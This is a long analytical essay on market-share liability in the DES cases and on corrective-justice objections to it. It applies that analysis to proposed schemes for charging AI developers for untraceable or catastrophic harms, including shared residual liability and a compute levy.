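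Simons, in *Jules Coleman and Corrective Justice in Tort Law*, calls Coleman's mixed conception "a strange and possibly incoherent graft". It combines the older idea that losses need repair with the idea that a wrongdoer must put right his wrong. The first idea does not explain why only wrongful losses count, since a storm can leave someone just as badly off. The second does not explain why the wrongdoer must pay for the loss, since he might put right the wrong by apologising or accepting punishment. Simons argues that combining the two ideas does not produce a complete explanation, and that Coleman needed a separate reason for connecting the wrong to the loss.

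Simons is also surprised by Coleman's conclusion that a public compensation scheme would extinguish victims' rights in corrective justice rather than satisfy them. He finds the distinction elusive and Coleman's explanation incomplete. The distinction determines whether a victim who receives money from a fund has received what the wrongdoer owed her, or has lost her claim against him and received something else.

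Even if Coleman's comparison with a debt is sound, it gives the proposed charges limited support. It shows that rivals' money could discharge a bankrupt developer's debt to its victims, but not that the rivals owe the victims that money. A friend may pay off someone's debt and leave the creditor with no further claim, but the creditor cannot demand that the friend pay. Sherwin adds that a third party who pays a debt can sometimes take over the creditor's rights, which would let the rivals pursue the responsible developer. That would help the rivals only if the developer later had money to pay them.

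Coleman accepted that corrective justice explains only part of tort law, and thought that strict product liability was better understood as a response to market failure. If he is right, tort law already includes some charges that do not correct a wrong, which helps answer the objection. But a manufacturer strictly liable for a defect pays only when its own product injured someone, so this precedent does not extend to firms that had no part in the injury.

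### How the objection applies to each charge

Charge 1 divides an untraceable loss among the five developers whose models the attackers might have used. Weinrib distinguished the DES makers from the hunters because the makers had sold their pills in different places, but that difference largely disappears when anyone with an internet connection can obtain a model. Lawfare describes the existing duty of care as one that a company owes to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. If all five developers carelessly released models that could help someone attack a water supply, they all endangered the residents of the same city.

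Unlike the hunters, the developers only supplied a tool that an attacker used. But Weinrib mentions a 1957 Quebec case in which two shopkeepers sold ammunition to a group of children, and one of the bullets injured someone. The claimant could not prove which shop the bullet came from, and neither shopkeeper knew about the other's sale. The court held both liable. Careless developers of interchangeable attack tools would be in much the same position.

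Weinrib's theory might therefore allow the residents to recover, but not through the payments that charge 1 provides for. If all three of his conditions hold, the residents can collect their whole loss from any of the five developers. If one of the five took reasonable care, the residents can collect nothing on this reasoning, because the model the attackers used may have come from a developer that wronged nobody. The same is true if one developer had blocked every user in the attackers' country, because that developer may never have endangered this city. The theory never produces a payment of one fifth, so a court that wanted to divide the loss would need a distributive reason or a different account of proof, such as Geistfeld's evidential grouping.

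The objection is strongest against charge 2, under which rivals pay what the responsible developer cannot. The doer and the sufferers are known, and the rivals are neither. The reasoning from the hunters' case does not apply, because the rivals did not prevent the victims from identifying the developer that harmed them. In Thomson's example, Simonson had at least fired at Summers before the evidence cleared him. A rival that took reasonable care is more like Simonson if he had been at home with a cold, and even Fischer and Ennis would not make him pay in that case. They might charge a rival that had carelessly put the same people in similar danger, but Friedman's proposal applies whether or not a rival did so.

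American courts take a similar approach. Puppe and Wright (2016) report that some courts have relaxed the requirement to prove causation when causation may exist but is generally impossible to prove. Courts do not impose liability when causation is clearly absent, unless excusing a defendant would distort a scheme that aims at rough justice. New York's refusal to release DES makers that could prove they did not cause the plaintiff's injury seems to be an example of this exception. The exception would not cover charge 2, because the court would already have identified the responsible developer.

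The objection defeats any claim that the rivals are paying damages for a wrong, but not the whole proposal, because Friedman defends the scheme by its effects and not as a remedy for a wrong. The rivals' payments are closer to compulsory insurance than to damages, so a careful developer can reasonably ask why it should pay them when taxpayers could. The answer has to be distributive, for example that developers profit from the dangerous activity and are better able than taxpayers to make it safer.

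Charge 3, damages for unrealised risk, has a doer but no sufferer. Weinrib requires an unreasonable risk to have turned into an injury to a particular person, so he would reject a claim when no one has been injured. A supporter of the charge could reply that exposure to danger is itself an injury, which would make the exposed person the sufferer.

Weil's version of charge 3 is harder to classify, because it uses a lawsuit by someone who did suffer harm. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, he argues that ordinary damages cannot deal with risks too large for the developer to pay for or insure against. He therefore proposes punitive damages on top of compensation. Suppose a model causes $1 million of damage in an incident that had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected catastrophic loss was $100 million, so a court might order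 the developer to pay $101 million.

Causation links this developer to this claimant, so the objection does not apply to the first $1 million in damages. It does apply to the other $100 million, which reflects the danger to everyone else. Corrective justice gives the claimant no better right to that money than it gives anyone else who was in danger.

Charge 4, the levy, does not depend on any of these links, because the statute would not require developers to have wronged anyone. A developer could still object that the rate was unfair or that the levy fell on the wrong firms, but having injured nobody would not be grounds for objecting.

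If the statute uses the levy to fund compensation and also abolishes the right to sue, developers still have no complaint in corrective justice, but victims might. A person injured by a careless developer would receive money from a fund that careful developers had also paid into, and could no longer hold the careless one to account. On Coleman's view, she would have no claim left once the fund had compensated her, but Simons's criticism shows that Coleman had not adequately explained why. A levy avoids this problem if it leaves victims free to sue and pays only for losses they cannot recover in court.

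## The charge that market-share liability is a disguised tax, and the defence of it as one

Weinrib argues that courts that divided the DES losses by market share were no longer correcting a wrong but distributing a burden. Other critics compare the payments to a tax. A company that sells petrol may owe duty on every litre, even if it has injured nobody. A DES maker's bill likewise depends on how much it sold, and the maker may owe the money to a woman whose mother never took its pills. On this view, a court that awards these damages is really taxing an industry and spending the proceeds on people it wants to help.

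### What the critics wrote

Few of these critics use the word "tax". Justice Richardson, dissenting in the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell* decision, used it only to describe an alternative to the majority's rule, a commentator's plan for a tribunal that would compensate victims from a tax on all manufacturers. He compared market-share liability itself to insurance, writing that the majority had made the drug industry "an insurer of all injuries" from defective drugs that nobody could trace.

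His objections still resemble complaints about an unfair tax. He thought the burden would fall unevenly, because claimants could sue only the companies within reach of California's courts, and those companies might have to pay for the absent ones. He thought the majority had chosen the companies partly for their wealth, which would create different rules for rich and poor defendants. He also asked why women who could not prove causation should do better than ordinary claimants. Someone injured by an identified company may get nothing if that company is bankrupt, whereas a market-share claimant can collect from a whole group.

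*Brown* dealt with part of this eight years later by limiting each company's liability to its own market share. A market-share claimant is still better protected than one whose only possible defendant is insolvent, although she will rarely recover her whole loss. The complaint about wealth is only partly fair. The majority argued that manufacturers could bear the cost more easily than their victims, but a company with 1 per cent of sales owes 1 per cent of the loss whether it is rich or poor.

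Schuck (1988, *In the Public Interest*), then a professor at Yale, saw *Sindell* as part of a wider change in American tort law. Traditionally, a claimant had to prove that particular conduct caused her injury and that the defendant was responsible for that conduct. *Sindell* weakened the second requirement, and perhaps removed it in some cases. Schuck thought judges were coming to treat the parties as "relatively interchangeable units within large, impersonal aggregations". He did not call market-share liability a tax, but he listed taxes among the tools that courts lack, since a judge in a tort case can usually only order one party to pay another.

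The word comes from Gifford (2006), in *The Death of Causation*. He wrote that no court had admitted to imposing "a targeted tax on manufacturers" and spending the proceeds on people with a related disease. His argument runs as follows:

1. Any system of compensation needs rules about who receives money and who pays it.
2. In ordinary tort law, wrongdoing and causation together settle both matters.
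3. When legislatures created workers' compensation, they stopped asking who had caused an accident. They replaced that question with detailed rules about which injuries qualified and which employers had to insure or contribute.
4. Judges later borrowed the idea of compensation without proof of individual causation, but did not borrow the detailed rules.
5. Market shares are the courts' most serious attempt at a substitute. They justify a company's payments only if its share roughly matches the harm its product did in total. If nobody can measure the shares, that justification fails.

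Gifford thinks nobody can measure each maker's share for most products. He contrasts DES with a Pennsylvania case about lead paint. A DES claimant needs sales figures for about nine months, the length of her mother's pregnancy. In the paint case, the child's house was painted many times between 1870 and 1977, and nobody knew exactly when. The body also absorbed some makers' pigments more readily than others.

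Inaccuracy alone does not turn damages into a tax. The majority in *Sindell* pointed out that juries already divide blame between careless parties by rough estimate. The objection is more serious when the errors consistently favour the same firms. Shares based on subscriber numbers, for example, would always overcharge the developer of a popular AI model with good safeguards.

Gifford discloses that in 2005 he testified to Wisconsin's legislature, on behalf of the Wisconsin Coalition for Civil Justice, for a bill to undo some of the consequences of *Thomas v. Mallett*. But he does not object to every charge that ignores causation. Under a federal scheme, a miner with black lung disease usually recovers compensation from his last employer, even if nobody can show that the dust there made him ill. Florida uses a formula based on insurance premiums to fund compensation for certain birth injuries.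 Gifford accepts that such formulas are poor guides to who caused what, but he thinks they work reasonably well for deciding who must contribute.

Gifford even thinks a legislated tax would treat companies better than Wisconsin's risk-contribution rule. Tax regulations specify how to calculate a company's bill, whereas a Wisconsin jury has to combine each company's market share with how badly it behaved, without any rule for weighing the two. His argument is therefore an objection to judges imposing such charges in lawsuits, and it gives companies little reason to complain about a levy that a legislature openly enacts.

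### The New York DES decision

Gifford describes market-share liability as an attempt to make each company pay, in total, for the harm its products did. New York's highest court abandoned that aim in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989). Chief Judge Wachtler recounts that nearly 500 DES suits were then pending in the state. About 300 companies had made the drug, entering and leaving the market throughout the 24 years it was sold for use in pregnancy.

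Many of the daughters who could not identify the maker had also run out of time to sue. New York's time limit for suing over a toxic substance ran from the date of exposure, so a woman could lose her claim before she knew she was ill. In 1984 the court refused to change this rule because it thought the legislature should decide. Two years later the legislature made the time limit for such injuries run from their discovery, and for one year it revived expired claims over five substances, including DES. The court expected about 800 revived DES suits. The legislature did not specify what should happen when a woman could not identify the maker.

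The companies argued that the revival was unconstitutional. The court upheld it, then cited it as a reason to help the claimants with the other problem. Wachtler wrote that a modern society would not expect innocent people to bear the cost of these injuries, particularly after the legislature had deliberately raised their hopes by reviving hundreds of claims. He also counted the revival among the features that made DES "a singular case", along with the identical pills and the long delay before injury. The statute is weaker support than this suggests, because it let the women sue but did not require a company to pay for injuries from another company's pills.

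The court still had to choose how to divide the losses. It called Wisconsin's method the most refined, because that method considered how each company had endangered the claimant. But the court did not want hundreds of juries each judging scores of companies. California had spent years litigating over local markets before settling on national figures. In New York, many claimants' mothers had taken the drug in other states, so local markets might have required a new set of shares for each case. The court adopted the national market "for essentially practical reasons".

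Wachtler acknowledged that this choice had a drawback. Suppose DES caused losses of $100 million in New York, and one company had 10 per cent of national sales but only 1 per cent of sales in the state. It would owe $10 million, although its pills had done $1 million of harm there. If every state used the same rule, such errors would largely cancel out, because a company that paid too much in New York would pay too little elsewhere. But Missouri and Iowa had already refused these claimants any remedy, and other states used different rules.

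Wachtler therefore gave up the justification California had used. He wrote that the New York rule could not rest on a belief that payments would match the harm each company had done in the state. National market shares also did not reflect the danger a company had created for a particular claimant. The court instead based each company's share of liability on its overall blame for marketing DES for use in pregnancy, which it measured by the risk the company had created for the public at large.

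A company could therefore not escape liability by proving that the claimant's mother had never taken its pills. Wachtler called it a "windfall" for a company to avoid paying because its pill was easier to recognise or because it had sold only to certain pharmacies. Neither fact made the company less blameworthy for selling the drug. A company could still escape liability by showing that it had not sold DES for use in pregnancy.

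The court balanced this by limiting the companies to several liability, as in California, even though some women would recover less than their full loss.

### The capsule maker and the tablets

Three judges joined Wachtler, and three took no part in the case. Judge Mollen agreed with the national market and with the revival of old claims, but he would have released from liability any company that could prove it had not supplied the pill.

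Upjohn, one of the makers, sold its DES for use in pregnancy in a soft elastic capsule with a liquid centre. Mrs Tigue remembered taking a white, round tablet, Mrs Margolies a hard, dark red pill, and Mrs Dolan a hard white tablet. Another company, Rexall, had sold its DES only through Rexall drugstores, and the Tigue and Margolies families had used other pharmacies. Mollen would have dismissed these families' claims against the companies their evidence ruled out, but the majority kept both companies in the litigation.

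Mollen wrote that a claimant may not recover from a defendant that could not have caused her injury, and that no other state with a collective rule for DES had refused to release such a defendant. He accused the majority of "judicial legislating" and argued that if the legislature had wanted such a radical rule, it could have enacted one when it revived the claims. He also thought the majority had in effect held the companies liable for acting together, without requiring proof of an agreement between them.

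Wachtler replied that a theory of joint action would have made every company liable for the whole loss, whereas the court had limited each to its own share. He also objected to Mollen's proposal to impose joint and several liability on the companies that could not clear themselves, so that claimants would recover in full. A small company that made an ordinary white tablet could then owe the whole of a loss it had almost certainly not caused, while a large company with a memorable pill might pay nothing. Mollen answered that the companies could seek contributions from one another, but that would not help a company if the other makers had disappeared.

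Wachtler's criticism of joint liability is sound, but it does not justify refusing to release Upjohn. A court could let companies clear themselves and still limit the others to their own shares, as California does.

The word "windfall" is also doubtful, because New York continued to apply the ordinary rules when a claimant could identify the maker. Suppose 1,000 women each suffer a loss of $100,000, one company sold a tenth of the pills, and every mother remembers whether she took its distinctive capsule. The 100 women whose mothers took it can sue that company for their full losses, which total $10 million. The other 900 cannot say which company made their mothers' tablets, so under *Hymowitz* the capsule maker also owes each of them a tenth of her loss, or $9 million in all. It therefore pays $19 million for causing $10 million of harm, while the tablet makers pay $81 million for causing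 $90 million.

The overpayment shrinks if fewer women can recognise the capsule, and disappears if none can. To the extent that they can, releasing the capsule maker would not give it a windfall, because it has already paid for the women it injured. Without the rule, the 900 women would receive $9 million too little, unless the court recalculated the tablet makers' shares. New York's rule makes the one company that certainly did not injure them pay that $9 million. A tax on sales would at least have charged that company only once for each capsule.

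### How closely each charge resembles a tax

The table compares the two DES rules with an ordinary judgment and with two of the proposed charges on AI developers: shared residual liability and a levy on the computing power used in training.

| | Ordinary tort judgment | *Sindell* | *Hymowitz* | Shared residual liability | Compute levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An injury and a successful claim | A DES injury whose maker nobody can identify | A DES injury whose maker nobody can identify | A judgment that the responsible developer cannot pay | Training a model |
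| Must the payer have done wrong? | Usually | Yes | Yes, by marketing DES for use in pregnancy | No | No |
| Causal link to the injury | The payer probably caused it | The payer may have caused it | None in the individual case | None, because another firm caused it | None, and there may be no injury |
| Exculpation | The payer need prove nothing unless the claimant first makes her case | The payer proves that it could not have made the pills | The payer proves that it did not sell DES for use in pregnancy | None on the ground of causation | None on the ground of causation |
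| Basis of the share | The loss that the payer caused | Share of the relevant market | Share of the national market | Estimated riskiness | Amount of computing power |
| Recipient | The injured person | The injured person | The injured person | Victims of the responsible developer | The treasury or a fund |

*Sindell* resembles a tax mainly because each company's share depends on its sales. Unlike a tax, it applies only to companies that acted wrongly, and a company can escape liability by proving that it could not have made the pills. The court also aimed to match each company's total payments to the harm it had done, which a government taxing petrol need not do. Calling the rule a tax is therefore an exaggeration if the market shares are reasonably accurate, but Gifford's criticism applies if they are not.

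*Hymowitz* is further from ordinary damages, since a company pays even when everyone knows it did not injure the claimant. But it resembles a fine more than a tax. People pay fuel duty without doing anything wrong, whereas the New York court made companies pay because it thought they were to blame for selling a dangerous drug. A speeding driver similarly pays a fine even if he hits nobody. The main difference is that a fine normally goes to the state, while in New York the money goes to a woman the company may not have injured.

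The accusation of disguise is also weakest here. Wachtler openly conceded "the lack of a logical link between liability and causation in a single case". Gifford quotes this concession, though it fits poorly with his description of market-share liability as an attempt to charge each company for the harm it caused. The court still called the payments damages, however, and the main thing it left unexplained was why these women in particular should receive them.

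Under Friedman's scheme, rivals would owe money because a statute placed them in a class, even if they had done nothing wrong. That makes the charge something like a tax. Unlike most taxes, it would fall due only after another firm's disaster, so it is closer to an assessment on the members of an insurance pool. The compute levy, by contrast, is a tax. A legislature would enact both charges openly, so neither would be disguised, and their supporters would have to defend them as what they are.

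### Why an industry might owe a tax for the harm it does

One can defend market-share liability by admitting that it distributes a burden and arguing that the distribution is right. The best-known source for this view is Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor who later became a judge. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that the way the law treats victims need not logically be linked to the way it treats those who injure them. Gifford reports in an earlier article that Calabresi and like-minded writers regarded the requirement of individual causation as "old-fashioned".

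Calabresi's argument, as Gifford explains it, starts from two aims of accident law, which are to discourage activities that lead to accidents and to spread the cost of the accidents that still happen so that it causes less hardship. To discourage a dangerous activity, the law has to make the people who engage in it pay, but the money need not go to the people they injured. Victims need compensation, but it can come from anyone who can spread the cost widely, so long as this does not weaken the incentive to be careful. The amount charged for the activity also need not equal the amount victims receive.

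Suppose each bottle of a drug does $10 of harm that nobody can trace to a particular maker. If the makers pay nothing, the price leaves out the $10, and people buy more of the drug than they would if the price included it. A charge of $10 a bottle corrects this, whoever receives the money. If all the bottles are equally dangerous, dividing the total loss among the makers by market share produces this charge.

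Calabresi also had a reason to prefer such a charge to compensation from general taxation. If taxpayers cover the injuries, the makers do not pay the full cost of the accidents they cause, and the public in effect subsidises the dangerous product. The same reasoning favours charging AI developers over making taxpayers pay for an AI catastrophe.

But a charge based on sales encourages firms to sell less of a dangerous product without giving them much reason to make it safer. Suppose ten developers share untraceable losses equally, and one of them could spend $1 million on a safeguard that would prevent $5 million of harm. Its bill would fall by only $500,000, so it would lose money by buying the safeguard. Shares based on riskiness would give it a better incentive, if a court or regulator could measure the improvement.

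Calabresi's argument also leaves open who should collect the charge, and Gifford notes that he did not recommend any particular system. Calabresi's teacher, Fleming James, cared most about spreading losses, and his first choice was public insurance against all accidents. His second choice was schemes like workers' compensation for particular kinds of accident, and he wanted courts to expand liability only if neither was available. When legislatures mostly failed to act, he and others turned to the courts. This history gives some support to the claim that market-share liability is a disguised tax, because James would have preferred an open scheme.

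David Rosenberg offered a defence that fits courts better. His 1984 article on mass exposure to harmful substances proposed what he called a "public law" vision of tort law. Schuck connects this vision with the methods that Judge Jack Weinstein endorsed in the Agent Orange litigation, a class action for some 2.2 million people exposed to dioxin while serving in the Vietnam War. These methods included hearing the claims together, relying on statistics about disease across the whole group, and charging defendants in proportion to any extra risk they had created, however small. A judge who uses these methods is regulating a danger to a population more than settling a dispute between two people.

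One reason to want proportional liability is that it makes a company's total bill equal the harm it did, even when nobody can tell which people it harmed. Suppose a town would normally have 100 cases of a disease, but has 120 after a company releases a chemical. The chance that the chemical caused any given patient's illness is only one in six, so under the ordinary standard the company pays nobody. If there had been 300 cases, the chance would be two in three, and the company would have to compensate all 300 patients although it had harmed only 200. Under proportional liability, the company pays a sixth of each patient's loss if there are 120 cases and two-thirds if there are 300.

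This answers the complaint that the company is paying for harm it did not do, but it does not explain how the money is divided among the patients. In the first case, 100 of the 120 receive money for an illness they would have had anyway, while the 20 the company harmed receive only a sixth of their losses. In *Hymowitz*, the defence does not answer even the complaint about the company, because national shares need not match the harm a company did in New York. Schuck also thought it too early for Rosenberg to claim success, because the appeal court in the Agent Orange case had cast doubt on the future use of such class actions.

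A further defence is that those who profit from a dangerous activity should bear its costs. Wachtler came close to this when he wrote that the companies that made DES for use in pregnancy, rather than the people the drug injured, should bear the loss. This argument answers Richardson's complaint about wealth, because a struggling company that had sold a lot of DES would have to pay and a rich company that had never sold it would not. It also gives a better reason for using sales figures, which measure a company's gain from the drug reasonably well even when they are a poor measure of the harm the company did.

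It is hard to decide what counts as the activity. Each DES maker profited only from its own pills, so a shared charge is justified only if the sale of DES is treated as a single activity that all the makers carried on. That is plausible for an identical drug that pharmacists dispensed from whatever stock they had. It would also be fairly plausible if several developers had carelessly released similar models and nobody could tell which one an attacker used.

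The argument that those who profit should pay is much less plausible for shared residual liability, because everyone knows whose model did the harm. The failed developer's investors and customers gained most directly from that model, while the developer's rivals may have lost business to it. On that argument, the investors should pay before the rivals, although company law usually limits their loss to what they invested. Supporters of the scheme could still say that all frontier developers profit from a line of business that occasionally ends in catastrophe. But the same could be true of the companies that supply their chips and run their data centres, so this is not a reason to charge rival developers in particular.

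### Who else should pay, and who else should be paid

Critics can accept all of this and still object. In an ordinary lawsuit, the claimant justifies the payment by what the defendant did to her, and nobody else's position matters. If the justification is instead that an industry should bear its costs, or that losses should fall where people can most easily bear them, it also applies to many people who are not parties to the case. A company that has to pay for such a reason can fairly ask why others in the same position do not, and an injured person who receives nothing can ask why others like her are compensated.

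The DES rules do badly by this standard. A company's bill depended on where the women it might have injured sued, so the same sales could lead to large payments in New York and none in Missouri. A woman whose mother took an unidentifiable tablet could collect from many companies, while one who knew that a bankrupt company had made the pills might collect nothing. Richardson raised this last point against *Sindell*, and it becomes stronger once a court stops claiming to match payments to harm, because wanting to spread losses gives no reason to prefer the woman who cannot identify the maker.

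Legislatures also draw arbitrary lines. The companies in *Hymowitz* complained that New York had revived claims over only five substances and that the choice was a political compromise. Wachtler replied that most legislation involves compromise, and that a legislature may deal with part of a larger problem first if it has a rational basis. A law can meet this low standard without being fair to the people it leaves out. But the legislature did have a reason to begin with DES, because it knew roughly how many people the drug had injured and could predict the effect on insurers.

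A supporter of market-share liability might add that partial help is better than none, and that a court's inability to compensate every injured person is no reason to refuse the ones in front of it. That is a good answer to a critic who would leave all the victims without help, but a less satisfactory one to a company such as Upjohn, which has to pay for the partial help while other companies in the trade do not.

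A public justification also has to fit the way the charge is calculated. If the purpose is to discourage danger, payments should depend on how dangerous each firm's conduct is. If the purpose is to make firms pay for what they gain, profit or revenue is a better measure. If the purpose is only to spread losses as widely as possible, there is no obvious reason to charge one industry rather than all taxpayers. Supporters often give all these reasons together, but a court or legislature has to choose one formula.

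Friedman's formula has this problem because it uses inputs that mostly measure a firm's size to set a charge for risk. A compute levy treats developers more equally than any of the lawsuits, because each pays the same rate for the same amount of training. But a developer that trained a large model only to forecast the weather would owe more than one that trained a smaller model capable of designing dangerous viruses. A legislature could defend the levy as a simple way to raise money from the largest firms, but it could not honestly call it a charge for the risk each developer created unless it adjusted the rate for the danger of each model.

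## Replies that keep causation and relax how it is proved

Calabresi and Rosenberg treat market-share liability as a way of regulating an industry. Some lawyers think this concedes too much to the critics. They argue that a DES maker pays for the same reason as any other defendant, because it wrongfully injured someone, and that the claimants lack only evidence of which company injured which woman. If they are right, market-share liability is a rule about proof and can be consistent with corrective justice.

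### Proving causation against a group

Geistfeld begins by asking why nearly all American courts accept the rule that made both hunters liable in *Summers v. Tice*, while many reject market-share liability because they think it abandons causation. The hunters' case is commonly explained by saying either that each hunter paid for exposing the victim to a 50 per cent risk or that the court lowered the standard of proof. Either explanation should lead courts to accept market-share liability as well, since a DES maker also created a risk and may also have caused the injury. The first explanation also conflicts with the courts' requirement that the victim sue every possible culprit. If the hunters had been paying for risk, Summers could have sued Tice alone and collected half his loss.

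Geistfeld therefore proposes a third explanation, which he calls evidential grouping. Summers proved causation to the ordinary standard against the two hunters as a group. One of them had certainly hit him, though neither man individually was more likely than not to have done so.

The difficulty is deciding who belongs in a group. The legal scholar Michael Green objected that one could also group the hunter who fired the pellet with a careless hunter across the county who hit nothing. The victim would also have escaped injury if both of those men had been careful.

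Geistfeld looks for a principle in cases where liability is less controversial. In one, two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and destroy a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so each person can truthfully say that the house would have burned down anyway. In another, one person fails to repair a car's brakes, and the driver then fails to press them and hits somebody. Each can say that taking care would have made no difference. Courts hold both fire-starters liable, and Geistfeld thinks it equally clear that both people should be liable for the car accident. Otherwise each wrongdoer could use the other's wrong to escape liability, and the victim would get nothing.

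From these cases he derives a rule. The claimant must first prove three things:

1. Each defendant may have wrongfully caused the injury.
2. At least one of them did cause it.
3. Each would be liable if it turned out to be the one that caused it.

After that, no defendant can avoid liability by blaming the others if the same argument would let all of them avoid it. A company can still show that it did nothing wrong or that it could not have caused the injury. The hunter on the other side of the county, for example, is not in the group because he could not have hit the victim. A company can also prove that a particular other defendant caused the injury, because the victim can then recover from that defendant.

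Geistfeld thinks this is fair to defendants because the ordinary standard of proof treats holding someone liable for harm they did not cause as equally bad as denying compensation to a victim who deserves it. That principle does not settle whether a court should consider the defendants separately or together. He also quotes Arthur Ripstein and Benjamin Zipursky, who wrote in "Corrective Justice in an Age of Mass Torts" (2001) that each side in a lawsuit has a right only to procedures that are not unfair, not to procedures that favour it.

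### Why each company owes only its share

Suppose a woman sues six DES makers, each with 10 per cent of the market. There is a 60 per cent chance that one of the six made her mother's pills, so she has proved causation against the group, though not against any single maker. If the court applied the hunters' rule unchanged, the six would owe her whole loss. Each would pay about 17 per cent of it, although each had only a 10 per cent chance of having injured her.

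Geistfeld considers this excessive. A conspirator is responsible for what the other conspirators do, but a DES maker is not responsible for its competitors' sales. It belongs to the group only because of the danger it created, so this danger should limit what it owes. Each of the six makers therefore pays 10 per cent of the woman's loss, and she recovers 60 per cent.

The same reasoning explains why Summers could recover in full. Both hunters were in court and their chances of having caused the injury added up to 100 per cent, so he could collect everything without either man paying more than his share. On this account, the two rules differ only because some of the possible culprits are missing from court in the DES cases. The account also implies that the "substantial share" of the market that *Sindell* required should mean more than half. A later California decision held that 10 per cent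 was not enough.

Geistfeld's argument does not support every version of the doctrine. New York's rule fails the first condition because it makes companies pay even if they can prove they did not make the pills. Wisconsin's rule violates the limit on shares because it allows a claimant to recover her whole loss from one company.

The argument also keeps the all-or-nothing threshold but applies it to the companies as a group. A woman recovers 51 per cent of her loss if she sues companies with 51 per cent of the market, but nothing if they have only 49 per cent. A company with a tenth of sales would owe money only in the first case, although it is equally likely to have injured her in both.

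### Whether the companies contradict themselves

Geistfeld is wrong to claim that defendants are inconsistent when each says that another of them probably caused the harm. Geistfeld reasons that their arguments together imply that nobody caused it. But if ten people hold the only ten tickets in a raffle, each can truthfully say that somebody else probably won, even though one of them did win. The defendants' arguments are consistent, but accepting them would be unjust because it would leave a wronged person without compensation.

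The case for grouping therefore depends on fairness, and Geistfeld's examples support it less than he suggests. Both fires reached the house, but the hunter who missed did not contribute to the victim's injury. Geistfeld accepts that before *Summers*, courts grouped defendants only when each one's conduct was necessary for the harm or enough to cause it. He extends the principle by arguing that the hunters together created the uncertainty about who fired the pellet, and so must share responsibility for the injury. One can accept this and still think that the hunter who missed did something less serious than wounding Summers.

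The philosopher Lewis Ross offers a better reason to help the victim. In *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, he argues that writers on statistical evidence have concentrated on possible unfairness to the defendant. He points out that when one member of a group clearly did the harm but no evidence shows which one, holding no one liable can be a serious injustice to the injured person. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* notes that courts accept statistics as a basis for liability in toxic-substance cases, although they reject them in several other settings. This weakens the claim that statistical proof is foreign to tort law, but it does not settle how much a company should pay when it probably did not harm the claimant.

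### What Ripstein and Zipursky require

Ripstein and Zipursky defend market-share liability on a narrower ground. A DES maker with substantial sales must have injured some of the daughters of women who took the drug, but it can tell each daughter that it probably did not injure her. If this defense always succeeded, the company would never pay for injuries it had certainly caused. As Geistfeld reports their argument, the makers would "concede and deny their liability to each plaintiff", and the Supreme Court of California in effect stopped this.

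The raffle shows why this argument is better than the charge of inconsistency. Someone who enters 1,000 raffles, with a one-in-ten chance in each, can say of any single prize that he probably did not win it, but he cannot say that he probably won nothing.

Ripstein and Zipursky accept that a company may owe money to a woman without proof that it injured her, as long as its total liability is roughly limited to the harm it did. But their argument "requires a completed wrong", meaning that the company must have injured someone. Geistfeld notes that it therefore does not cover the two hunters, because the one who missed injured nobody. Weinrib, by contrast, accepted the liability of both hunters but rejected market-share liability, so theorists who agree that corrective justice is important still disagree about which rule it permits.

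### The matching argument in numbers

Ripstein and Zipursky's limit depends on a claim the court in *Sindell* also relied on, that each company pays for about as much harm as it caused. How closely the two amounts match depends on the number of separate injuries.

Suppose three careless firms hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the market for an equally dangerous product, and 1,000 people each suffer a separate injury costing $1 million. Nobody can trace any of the injuries to a particular firm. Under market-share liability, each victim receives $500,000 from the first firm, $300,000 from the second and $200,000 from the third. In total, the firms pay $500 million, $300 million and $200 million, which matches the harm each is expected to have caused.

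The actual amounts will differ a little by chance. If a firm has market share p and there are n independent injuries of equal size, the standard deviation of its share of the harm is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For the smallest firm, this is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8/1,000, or about 1.3 percentage points. The firm pays $200 million, and the harm it caused will nearly always be between $175 million and $225 million.

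Now suppose there is only one injury, a catastrophe that costs $100 billion. The smallest firm caused it, but nobody can establish this. Market-share liability produces a very different result:

| | 1,000 injuries of $1 million | One catastrophe of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 per cent firm pays | $200 million | $20 billion |
| It caused | About $200 million | $100 billion |
| The other two firms pay | $800 million | $80 billion |
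| They caused | About $800 million | Nothing |
| Standard deviation of the 20 per cent firm's share of the harm | 1.3 percentage points | 40 percentage points |

In the first case, every victim recovers in full and every firm pays for roughly what it did, but at least half of each victim's money comes from firms that did not injure her. Geistfeld reports that the legal theorist Richard Wright defends this as a "second-best" outcome when courts cannot match each firm to its own victims. It should satisfy anyone mainly concerned that firms not pay for other people's wrongs, but it will not satisfy Weinrib, because he treats each injury as a separate wrong.

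In the second case, what each firm pays no longer matches the harm it caused. The smallest firm caused either all of the harm or none of it, and there are no other cases to cancel out the errors. The other two firms pay $80 billion for harm they did not cause.

A large number of victims does not solve the problem. If one attack on a water supply injures 1,000 people, the same AI model contributed to all their injuries, so the standard deviation is still 40 points. A long record of minor accidents hardly helps either. Adding 999 separate accidents of $1 million each to the $100 billion catastrophe reduces the standard deviation only to 39.6 points, because the catastrophe still accounts for almost all the harm. The matching argument works only when there are many independent losses, none much larger than the rest, so it could work for frequent, modest AI harms such as fraud, but not for a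 rare disaster.

Ripstein and Zipursky's requirement fails in the same circumstances. After one catastrophe, there is an 80 per cent chance that a firm with a 20 per cent share has injured nobody. It would take four separate catastrophes before the firm had probably caused at least one.

A supporter could answer that each firm's payment matches the chance, before the catastrophe, that the firm would be its cause. The smallest firm had a one-in-five chance and pays a fifth of the loss, which gives it a reason to reduce the danger. But the payment then matches the risk the firm created rather than an injury it caused, and Geistfeld developed evidential grouping to avoid relying on liability for risk.

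### What grouping can still do after one disaster

The hunters' case was also a single event, and none of Geistfeld's three conditions involves other victims. If all three firms carelessly released models that could have helped with the attack, investigators know the attackers used one of these models, and all three firms are in court, then the victims have proved causation against the group. Evidential grouping would let them recover $50 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion from the three firms, even though the matching argument fails.

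This is an advantage for charge 1, under which developers share a loss that cannot be traced to any one of them. But the firms that did not cause the disaster have the same complaint as the hunter who missed, and a court could not reassure them that their payments would even out over many cases. It would have to justify charging them on the grounds that they carelessly endangered these victims, that one of the defendants certainly caused the harm, and that letting every defendant avoid paying would be worse.

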